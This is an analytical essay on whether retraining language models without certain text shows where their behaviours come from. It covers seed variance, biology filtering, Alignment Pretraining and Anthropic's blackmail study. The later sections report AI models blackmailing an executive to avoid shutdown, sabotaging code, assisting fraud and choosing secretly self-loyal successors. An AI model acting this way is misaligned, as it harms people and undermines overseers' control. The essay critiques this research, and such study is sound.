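Published standard deviations between training runs range from a tenth of a point to almost nine points. The lowest figure comes from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), for a 1.6-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests. But that paper repeated only the last tenth of training, which leaves out the early period when runs diverge most easily. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with three seeds mostly varied by 1 to 3 points, and by at most 6.9, on a programming test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives variances of 12 to 18 for three language tasks after fine-tuning, or standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points.

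The spread also depends heavily on the behaviour. Among the five models that Dai and colleagues trained on the full corpus, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for agreement in phrases like "this gray book" and 8.7 points for sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", which the models had barely learned. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports a similar pattern across more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical test and training setup. Most results were stable over three seeds, and the tests whose results varied more tended to have low accuracy.

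Other behaviours may be much steadier than accuracy. In the Greek project, all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and typically wrote between 132 and 152 words of reasoning, even though their accuracy differed by 7.7 points. How much a chatbot's rate of flattery would vary across seeds can't be predicted from published accuracy figures, so the experimenter has to measure it.

An experimenter can identify noisy tests in advance from a training run she already has, by checking how much each test's score fluctuates between checkpoints, the versions of the model saved during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Tests on which these models varied a lot were usually also tests on which a single model's score fluctuated between checkpoints. On one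 science test, the score moved within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. Averaging the score over the last few checkpoints makes it steadier, but neither step shows whether the whole run was an outlier.

### How many runs an experiment needs

Suppose the standard deviation σ between seeds is 2 points, and the experimenter wants to detect an effect δ of 3 points, such as the fall in flattery from 30 to 27 percent. With n runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n).

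She accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, so the difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. She also wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of 3 points, which adds another 0.84. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 9 ≈ 7

That means about 7 runs per arm, or 14 models in total (21 with a matched random control). The formula assumes she knows σ. If she has to estimate it from the same runs, she needs 8 or 9 per arm. With only one run per arm and σ known, the difference would have to exceed about 5.5 points to pass the same threshold.

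Small effects quickly become too expensive to detect because the number of runs needed is proportional to 1/δ². Halving the difference from 3 points to 1.5 quadruples the runs needed, to 28 per arm. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for a 90 percent chance of detection, they would have needed about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. They could not afford either number of runs.

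Even those numbers are uncertain, because three runs are too few to estimate σ precisely. The estimate was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting the 6.3-point effect would take three runs per arm if σ were at the bottom of that interval and about 400 if it were at the top. A pilot experiment with three seeds can show that noise is a problem, but researchers can't reliably choose a sample size from it.

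Pairing can reduce the number of runs. The experimenter trains one model in each arm with seed 1, one in each arm with seed 2, and so on, then analyses the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of paired models, the formula becomes

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²(1 − ρ)/δ²

With ρ = 0.5, pairing reduces the 7 runs per arm to 4, or to about 6 once she allows for having to estimate the spread. With ρ = 0, pairing saves no runs.

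Dai and colleagues published enough figures about their paired runs to check how much correlation a shared seed produces. For sentences like "Only Bill would ever complain", pairing helped considerably. The standard deviation of the difference between removing influential sentences and removing random ones was 4.6 points, while unrelated runs with the same spread would have given about 8.1. But across all 15 grammatical phenomena, the paired figure was lower than the unpaired one for eight and higher for seven. These estimates are rough because they come from only five pairs, but they give little reason to rely on a large benefit from pairing. The early divergence that Kwok and colleagues found may explain this, since removing 60,000 sentences disturbs training from the start.

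Five pairs also limit how strong the statistical evidence can be. Dai and colleagues used a sign-flip test, which starts by assuming that the choice of removed sentences made no difference. Under that assumption, each pair's difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations that give an average at least as large as the observed one. That share always includes the observed combination, so the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 1/32, or about 0.031. The two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 1/16, so it cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold however large the effect is.

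Dai and colleagues got the minimum of 1/32 because the difference had the same sign in all five pairs. Their 18,416 test items do not lower this minimum, because only more training runs show how a new run might turn out. They reduced the risk of a false alarm by averaging over the 15 phenomena and running a single test. Testing each phenomenon separately at the 1/32 level would have given about a 38 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests were independent.

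### Side effects of removing text

More seeds do not correct a faulty filter, because every model in the arm learns from the same badly filtered corpus.

Even a filter for grammar can delete text it should have kept. One filter that Dai and colleagues reused looks for a negation anywhere before one of 40 expressions such as "ever". It would catch "She did not stay long, but call her if you ever visit", where "ever" depends on "if" rather than "not". A filter's results can also change with the software version. An earlier study's filter for passive sentences marked 2.67 percent of the corpus, but 4.30 percent when Dai and colleagues ran it with a newer parser and slightly different text preparation.

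A matched random control does not fully solve this problem, because a filter's mistakes are rarely random. A filter for flattering posts might also delete many polite replies and thank-you notes. The experimenter can read samples of what the filter removed and kept, and add an arm that removes only polite posts that contain no flattery.

Removing text also changes the proportions of what remains. An earlier grammar filter, for example, accidentally increased the share of questions with "wanna". In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) give a reason to take such shifts seriously. They trained models with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested whether the models continued "Sue cried because" with "she". After 925 training steps, one model chose correctly on 94 percent of items of this kind. By step 3,500 it was almost always wrong, although the training text had not changed.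 The more common pattern of writing "he" had displaced the rule of matching the pronoun to the name.

The rule survived in models trained on children's stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name. To test whether this frequency was the reason, the researchers changed "she" to "he" after girls' names. The rule disappeared in all three runs when they changed every case, but survived when they changed 44 percent of cases. They found a similar gradient for the choice between "a" and "an".

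They conclude that filtering can make a model lose a rare rule even when every example of the rule stays in the training data. For instance, an experimenter might delete some unrelated text and refill the corpus with pages mostly about men. All the sentences about Sue would still be there, but the competing habit would be stronger. If a behaviour disappeared after such a filter, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the deleted text had taught it.

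This conclusion is an inference from edited text, since Li and Sreedhar did not run a filtering experiment. Frequency also can't fully explain the result, because the rule did not return when they added supporting sentences to the web text, even at three times the density found in the stories. Larger models may be less vulnerable. In a family of public models, the final collapse was deepest in the smallest model and disappeared by 410 million parameters. The finding is still a good reason to look at several checkpoints, because a skill that a model learned and then lost looks the same at the end of training as one it never learned.

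If the experimenter neither replaces the removed text nor shortens training, the model has to read some of the remaining text again. Removing 18.5 percent of a corpus means reading the rest about 1.2 times to reach the original number of tokens. This repetition is probably harmless to general performance. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which repeating text up to four times caused almost no increase in average prediction error. But repetition could still strengthen a particular behaviour if the repeated text encourages it.

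### When controls overturn a result

Kirouane and Petrocheilos selected 15,607 Greek reasoning examples that scored well for showing real reasoning, with false starts and corrections. A model trained on these did as well as one trained on all 62,562, which suggested that careful selection could replace quantity. The researchers then trained a model on 15,607 examples drawn at random. It scored 69.0 percent, compared with 69.5 for the model trained on the selected examples, although they had predicted a gap of more than 2 points. On this test, 15,607 examples were enough, and selecting them carefully made no detectable difference.

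A longer dispute of this kind concerns "pre-pretraining", which trains a model briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before any ordinary text. Comparing that model with one that skips this stage is an ablation of the artificial data. A 2025 study reported, from a single run, that a 1-billion-parameter model with pre-pretraining could reach the same performance as one without it using 33 percent fewer tokens of ordinary text.

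Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment in six European languages with three seeds per setup. For their smallest models they tried 48 combinations of language, bracket type and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. All three runs improved in 20 combinations, all three got worse in 6, and the results were mixed in 22. English did best: all three runs improved in seven of its eight combinations.

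The technique may still work in some cases. More combinations improved all three times than the 6 or so out of 48 that would be expected if every run were a coin toss. This excess is weaker evidence than it appears, because combinations that share a baseline run are not independent. But almost half the combinations had mixed results, so a researcher who trained one pair of models could easily have reported a gain or a loss that the next seed would reverse.

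Stern and colleagues questioned whether the baseline was fair, because a model that gets pre-pretraining on artificial data in addition to its ordinary training has used more computation. They fixed the total, so any computation used on artificial data was unavailable for ordinary text. Pre-pretraining never led to better predictions of ordinary text than using all the computation on ordinary text. This held even when they had only 100 million tokens of ordinary text and had to repeat them, and also for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens.

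Adding the artificial stage to a fixed amount of ordinary text helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens, but with the best-performing choice of starting parameters, the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens. Stern and colleagues also reproduced a published gain of 5.4 percent in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Changing the scale of some of the random starting parameters improved the baseline by 9 percent and eliminated the gain. The original comparison had used the same setting for both arms, but that setting put the baseline at a disadvantage.

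Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. Bracket training raised the average score on a set of general tests by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset. They also matched computation, using a control that trained on ordinary text for the same 500 extra steps, and bracket training beat it by about a point on average.

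But almost all their results come from single runs, and their error bars show variation between checkpoints of one run, not between seeds. The control also restarted the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, when the extra stage ended. Stern and colleagues found that this made their own ordinary-text control worse. The two studies used different starting parameters and emphasised different measurements, so they don't directly contradict each other. The evidence against a benefit is stronger for predicting text than for general tests, where more seeds and a better control could still change the conclusion.

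### A checklist for published claims

Someone reading that a portion of training data caused a behaviour can check the following:

1. How many models did the researchers train in each arm, and do the error bars describe differences between those models or only between test questions and answers?
2. Is the effect large compared with the variation between seeds for this particular behaviour?
3. Did the researchers choose the test, the scoring rule and the checkpoint before they saw the results? If not, does the effect survive other reasonable choices?
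4. Does removing an equal amount of similar, randomly chosen text have a smaller effect?
5. Did anyone read samples of the text the filter removed and the text it kept?
6. What took the place of the removed text, and did every arm get the same computation and equally good settings?
7. Did unrelated abilities stay the same?
8. If the researchers found no effect, did they train enough models to detect one that would matter?

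## What retraining experiments on billion-parameter language models found

In 2025 and 2026, two overlapping groups of researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text from which they had removed one subject. The first group removed text about dangerous biology, and the second removed text about artificial intelligence. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran an experiment like the first. It later traced a notorious behaviour of Claude's to stories in the training data, but without retraining a model on data that lacked those stories.

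### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for a safeguard that users could not easily undo. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and train it further. A few hundred training steps are usually enough to remove a learned refusal to answer dangerous questions. The researchers expected it to be much harder to add knowledge that the model had never acquired.

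All models trained on the same number of tokens, 500 billion of web text followed by 50 billion of midtraining data that included many scientific papers. A language model extracted technical terms for the filter from 15,231 papers on subjects close to biological weapons, and pruning left 6,178 terms. The strong filter discarded every document containing at least two of them, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents and 9 percent of the midtraining documents. On a labelled test set it missed only 2 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of those it flagged were harmless. A weaker version passed the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier for a second check and removed only 5 percent of them.

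The target was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of them right, so a model can do well while knowing little biology. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also used a second format that presented each answer to the model separately, and they counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

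| Percent correct | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, guessable questions dropped | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Each answer scored by itself | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Guessing would score 25 percent in the first two rows. The strong filter removed all of the model's advantage over guessing when each answer was scored by itself, but only about two-fifths of it in the multiple-choice format. The size of the effect depends on the scoring rule, as it did for sentences with "anymore". Scoring each answer by itself is probably closer to a test of knowledge, because it leaves less room for the tricks that help with multiple-choice exams.

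The filter might also have removed documents that gave the models practice in answering biology exam questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 more documents with multiple-choice questions, after removing any documents that contained the listed biology terms. Both models gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

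The paper's error bars cover variation between repeated attacks on finished models, but not between training runs. However, the researchers trained a model with each of the four combinations of strong and weaker filtering in the two stages of training. The four models scored between 34 and 37 percent on multiple choice and between 24 and 27 percent in the other format. Chance variation in a single filtered run is therefore unlikely to explain the difference from the unfiltered model, although all four comparisons depend on the same unfiltered model.

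They did not train a control model with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed. This matters less for factual knowledge than it would for most behaviours, because the general scores hardly changed. It still leaves open how much of the loss of knowledge came from removing dangerous passages and how much from removing harmless biology along with them.

### Whether the ignorance lasted

The researchers then tried to teach the models the filtered subject by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about it. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this additional training as unfiltered models with safeguards added after training.

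Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles showed the difference even more clearly. It quickly undid a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores. The safeguard had suppressed knowledge that was still in the parameters, and the filtered models had much less of that knowledge to recover.

The filtered models could still understand and apply the missing facts when someone supplied them. Given the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. No defence that the researchers tried withstood an attacker who combined extra training with supplied text.

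The researchers also had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors in them. They mixed these false versions into midtraining, expecting to reduce the models' knowledge of the subject further. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the target questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary, which made correct guesses more likely.

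### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment from Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, also published in August. Their filter covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of documents. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so they did not need to repeat documents to replace those the filter removed.

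Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, slightly less than the strong filter removed in the multiple-choice version of *Deep Ignorance*. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of brief online posts, O'Brien described the two studies' results as similar.

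The 2.9-point drop came from one of several thresholds for how harmful a document had to look before the filter removed it. Chen and colleagues highlighted this threshold because it balanced safety and usefulness well. A result picked in this way tends to look somewhat better than it would in a new pair of models.

Their failures are just as relevant to tracing a behaviour. They compared six ways of recognising dangerous text, using examples written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules did best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it only to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. An experimenter who had tried only that filter could have concluded that the dangerous documents contributed nothing, when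 in fact the filter had failed. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the examples they had used to compare the classifiers.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, as it does for facts. A precise fact may appear in only a few documents, but a model can pick up a tone or a habit from almost any text. They tested two existing 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on text that other researchers had filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to help with harmful requests, and a prompt full of bad examples made it misbehave more easily. Flattery and blackmail are also propensities, so the biology results are a poor guide to what would happen if the suspected sources of those behaviours were removed.

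### Removing and adding text about AI

The second large experiment is about misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of the people a system is supposed to serve. Language models are trained on text that includes a great deal of writing about machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. Developers later tell the model that it is an AI. Some researchers worry that it will then behave like the AIs in that writing, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

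In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with the same size of model and almost the same training setup as *Deep Ignorance*. Their baseline was that project's unfiltered model, taken after pretraining and given a new midtraining stage. They trained another model on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, written by language models, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

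The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from published material on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developer's goals, or secretly loyal to the model's own goals while appearing to comply. The researchers report how often a model picks the misaligned action.

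They based 2,671 of the questions on articles, blog posts and podcasts, and produced roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each question. Because good results on these questions might only show that the model had read something close to the answer, they wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training.

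| Training text | Article questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Article questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Bad-AI documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Good-AI documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| AI text removed, good-AI documents added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 12.8 |

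Before post-training, removing the text about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the held-out ones. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over fully to the held-out questions. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the article questions but barely changed it on the held-out ones, so the harmful effect may have been limited to situations the documents described.

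The held-out questions are a fair check for memorised answers, but they have the same two-option format and cover the same sort of dilemma. Choosing well between two options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say their models were too weak for more realistic tests.

### How firm the numbers are

Each row of the table comes from a single training run. The paper's error bars show how results vary when the same model is given the same questions in eight ways (four wordings, each with both orders of the options), so they leave out the variation between training runs. The researchers say they could not afford to train with several seeds. They cite evidence that training is fairly stable, including the PolyPythias runs, although two of the ten largest models in that set were outliers.

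With one run per arm, a difference has to exceed about 2.8 times the standard deviation between seeds to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. Nobody has measured that standard deviation for this test, but it is possible to calculate how large it could be before each result on the article questions became doubtful:

- **Good-AI documents added:** the fall of 36 points would pass with a standard deviation of up to about 13 points.
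- **AI text removed:** the fall of 14 points would pass with up to about 5.
- **Bad-AI documents added:** the rise of 6 points would pass with up to about 2.

Standard deviations for other behaviours have ranged from 0.1 points to almost 9. The first result is therefore very hard to attribute to luck, especially since all six models trained with good-AI documents, added at various stages, scored below 10 percent before post-training. Removal probably had an effect too, but this is less certain, and the effect of the bad-AI documents in this arm could easily be noise.

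The unfiltered baseline was also the model most inclined to pick an option because of its position. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50 percent. A preference for one position therefore pulls a model's score towards 50 percent, and the baseline's 44.7 percent may partly reflect this.

Suppose position alone decided a fifth of a model's answers, so that it chose the first option 60 percent of the time, and the model otherwise behaved like the filtered one. It would score about 35 percent instead of 31. Position bias of that size would explain roughly 4 of the 14 points between the two models, and the rest would need another explanation.

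### What else the AI filter removed

The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and 7.9 percent of the midtraining text. The researchers wanted it to catch all 230 sample documents about misaligned AIs or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, and accepted many false positives to achieve this. It excluded any document that contained certain terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer". It also excluded documents that contained both a word like "robot" and a word from a list of negative terms, which included "goals". It would therefore probably have removed pages about electrical transformers and reports of goals scored in robot football matches.

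One removed document was a podcast transcript that consisted mostly of an advertisement for a free course on networking, followed by a guest's remark about genocidal conflict with another intelligent species. Many of the removed documents were about science, software, ecology, the military or government. The researchers refilled the corpus by repeating other documents, which slightly increased every remaining subject's share.

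The arm without AI text therefore lacks neutral journalism about AI, much technical writing and various unrelated pages, as well as stories about evil machines. A control arm with the same amount of text removed at random would have shown how much the loss and repetition of text mattered in general. Another arm could have removed neutral text about AI and kept the stories about evil machines. The paper describes neither arm, so its result supports the claim that something in this 9 percent raised the rate of misaligned choices, but does not establish that the negative stories did.

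Scores on general tests barely changed, averaging 49 percent for the unfiltered model and 48 percent for the filtered one after post-training. Before post-training, when told that it was an AI, the filtered model chose more answers typical of narcissists and psychopaths on a personality test than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave, so its answers were closer to random. Removing text about AI made the model look better on one test of character and worse on another, so an experimenter who used only the personality test might have concluded that such text improves a model's behaviour.

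### After post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations followed by pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This reduced the effect of removing AI text from 14 points to 4 on the article questions. But the effect was about 10 points when the researchers began the test by telling the model it was an AI assistant. The effect of adding good-AI documents also shrank, but was still 22 points.

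The model that had read the extra bad-AI documents made the most misaligned choices before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer than both the unfiltered and the filtered model, on both sets of questions. The researchers suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. That would fit earlier findings that some toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to correct. But the result comes from a single run, and the model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still reading bad-AI documents at the same rate. The researchers could not explain that drop.

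The timing of the documents also mattered. When the researchers added bad-AI documents only during midtraining, the rate of misaligned choices rose to 67 percent before post-training. When they added them in a short extra stage after midtraining, it rose to 74 percent. After post-training, both models still made misaligned choices about 45 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the baseline. Similar documents therefore left the finished model better or worse than the baseline depending on when the researchers added them, so a developer who tested only the finished assistants could have concluded that stories about evil AIs either reduce misalignment or increase it.

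Good-AI documents also had more effect late in training. Measured before post-training, misaligned choices fell to 6 percent when the documents were added only during midtraining, and to 1 percent when they were added only in the short final stage. Each of these models was trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model given such documents throughout. The researchers conclude that changes made late in training give most of the benefit.

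After post-training, whether that conclusion holds depends on which model is tested and on the test's opening instruction. Without an opening instruction, the final-stage model kept about nine-tenths of the improvement seen in the model trained on the documents throughout, but the midtraining model kept only half. When the instruction described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the midtraining model kept about four-fifths. These results don't show that removing AI text late would work as well as adding documents late, because the filtered models had AI text removed from both stages.

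The improvement survived 700 million tokens of further training on programming and multiple-choice questions, but it did not consistently protect against emergent misalignment. After the researchers trained the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them, including the one trained earlier on text about well-behaved AIs, began to give harmful answers on other subjects.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

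In 2025 Anthropic tested what its models would do if threatened with replacement. In one fictional scenario, an AI that can read and send a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), and models from several other companies did so in about 80 percent or more.

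Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, set out three possible explanations. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded this kind of action. Other training, such as training on difficult tasks, might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. They concluded that this gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model acts through tools.

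One of several kinds of evidence was a test that changed only the AI's name in a related scenario about sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied the model's good behaviour partly to the Claude character, and that its other ideas of how AIs behave were worse.

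Next, they tried to change those other ideas by training a model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories. In the stories, an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but misbehaviour in the test scenarios fell significantly. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

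They also followed the effect through reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They used four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning, and the fourth version improved as well. This suggests that reinforcement learning was not teaching the model to blackmail, since misbehaviour would then be expected to rise.

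This is reasonable evidence for a gap in safety training. It is weaker evidence against the second explanation, because the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only harmlessness exercises, which the researchers had chosen as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The experiment left out the difficult programming and reasoning tasks of a full training run, so it can't show whether those tasks have bad side effects.

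The further claim, that the model's expectations came from fiction about evil AIs, has much less support. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely learned these expectations" from science fiction, but none of their experiments removed science fiction from pretraining. The model could also have learned the pattern from thrillers in which a cornered human uses a secret as leverage, from news reports about extortion, or from essays predicting that AIs will resist being shut down. The name test doesn't distinguish between these sources, because all of them could influence a character that isn't called Claude.

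### Why a remedy does not identify a source

The fall from 65 to 19 percent shows that added documents can reduce blackmail. Testing the claim about where the blackmail came from requires comparing a model pretrained on the suspected stories with one pretrained without them. The added documents could reduce blackmail even if those stories didn't cause it, since a model that had learned to blackmail from crime novels might also improve after training on documents about principled AIs.

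*Alignment Pretraining* tested adding good-AI documents and removing other text about AI, both separately and together. After post-training, adding the documents lowered misaligned choices on the article questions by 22 points, while removing text about AI lowered them by 4. The second figure could not have been worked out from the first. When the training data included the good-AI documents, misaligned choices rose slightly with the other text about AI removed, from 13.2 to 15.6 percent, although a change that small could be due to chance.

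Kutasov and colleagues also found remedies that had nothing to do with fiction. They trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Misbehaviour in the test scenarios fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent, as much as with a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. In another experiment, they added descriptions of tools to harmlessness exercises that did not require tools, and the model improved faster on the same scenarios. Because such different remedies worked, the success of any one of them does not establish whether the behaviour originated in evil-AI stories, a shortage of conversations about ethics or a shortage of tool descriptions. The two shortages may be gaps in training that let the behaviour through, but they reveal little about which pretraining documents taught it.

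Even as a remedy, the stories have an effect that is hard to interpret. In the first experiment, the comparison model skipped the extra stage entirely, so the difference includes any effect of training on more documents, whatever their content. The researchers added that they do not know what the stories need to contain, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a good AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and loyal machine companion, and used them in midtraining. The novels reduced misaligned choices much less than short documents about AIs in high-stakes situations did. This result may differ from Anthropic's because Claude is a far more capable model, or because Anthropic's stories explained the characters' reasons at length.

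Still, Anthropic's reading is plausible. It fits the name test and the filtering result from the 6.9-billion-parameter models, in which less text about AI led to fewer misaligned choices. The researchers were also trying to decide which stage of training to repair, so knowing that the safety training had a gap mattered more than knowing which documents filled it. They list among the study's limitations that they cannot fully explain several of their findings.

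Anthropic researchers continued this line of work in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also from May 2026. They taught models the content of the document that specifies their behaviour, which improved how the models generalised from later safety training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* then described newer models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other scenarios, so models that almost never blackmail in the original test can still misbehave in related ways elsewhere. Kutasov's team had seen this on a smaller scale. Training directly on scenarios like the test made the blackmail almost disappear, but the model still misbehaved more than later ones in situations unlike those it had trained on.

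### How the claim grew

The wording became more definite as the finding was repeated, starting with Anthropic's own publicity. In its technical post, Anthropic wrote "most likely" and attributed the blackmail first of all to a gap in safety training. Euronews (2026) reported that the company wrote on the social network X that it believed the "original source of the behaviour" was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. That sentence was still hedged with "we believe", but it didn't mention that nobody had removed the text to see what happened.

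The Next Web's headline left out the hedge, and the article said the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction. Further down, the writer called the explanation plausible but doubted whether it was complete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) also had a confident headline, but the article quoted the "most likely" from the technical post alongside the stronger public statement.

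## Why large models are rarely retrained to explain a behaviour

To test whether stories about evil AIs taught Claude to blackmail people, Anthropic could have retrained it without those stories. Cost is the usual explanation for why developers don't run such experiments. Simple arithmetic shows that this is true for the largest models, but also that a big company could easily afford the experiment on a smaller model, and companies seldom publish those either.

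### The price of one experiment

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text about AI. Each run required about 2.3 × 10²² operations, and they report that it took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 processors. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so each run used about 32 percent of the processors' theoretical capacity. This is normal for pretraining, so the reported GPU-hours are consistent with the operation count.

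Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, with $2 as the general trend. At those prices, one run costs $30,000 to $60,000. Detecting a 3-point effect when results vary by 2 points between seeds takes about seven runs per arm, so a two-arm experiment costs $420,000 to $840,000. Adding a matched random control as a third arm raises the total to between $630,000 and $1.3 million.

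The computing needed to retrain a commercial model is harder to estimate because developers rarely publish the details. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Using satellite images of a data centre in Arizona and other evidence, Epoch estimated that the model's final training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 processors for 90 to 165 days. Values near the middle of those ranges, about 63,000 processors for 122 days, give about 185 million GPU-hours.

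According to Epoch AI in September 2026, the largest training run of known size was for xAI's Grok 4, which surpassed GPT-4.5 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 22,000 times as many as one of Tice and colleagues' models took, and would need about 440 million H100-hours at the same efficiency. Larger runs of unpublished size may well exist.

The table uses the same hourly prices for each model. It includes a hypothetical training run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, about the scale of the largest OLMo 3 model.

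| Model | H100-hours per run | Cost of one run | Cost of 14 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 20,000 | $30,000–60,000 | $420,000–840,000 |
| 32 billion parameters, 5.5 trillion tokens | 930,000 | $1.4–2.8 million | $20–39 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 185 million | $280–555 million | $3.9–7.8 billion |
| Grok 4 | 440 million | $660 million–1.3 billion | $9–18 billion |

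The estimates in the last two rows are rough. Taking all of Epoch's low estimates for GPT-4.5 gives a cost of $130 million per run, and taking all the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The Grok 4 figure is probably too low if much of its training was reinforcement learning, which uses processors less fully than pretraining does. But a company that owns its hardware doesn't pay rental prices. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that count only the hardware and energy a run uses up, which put the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

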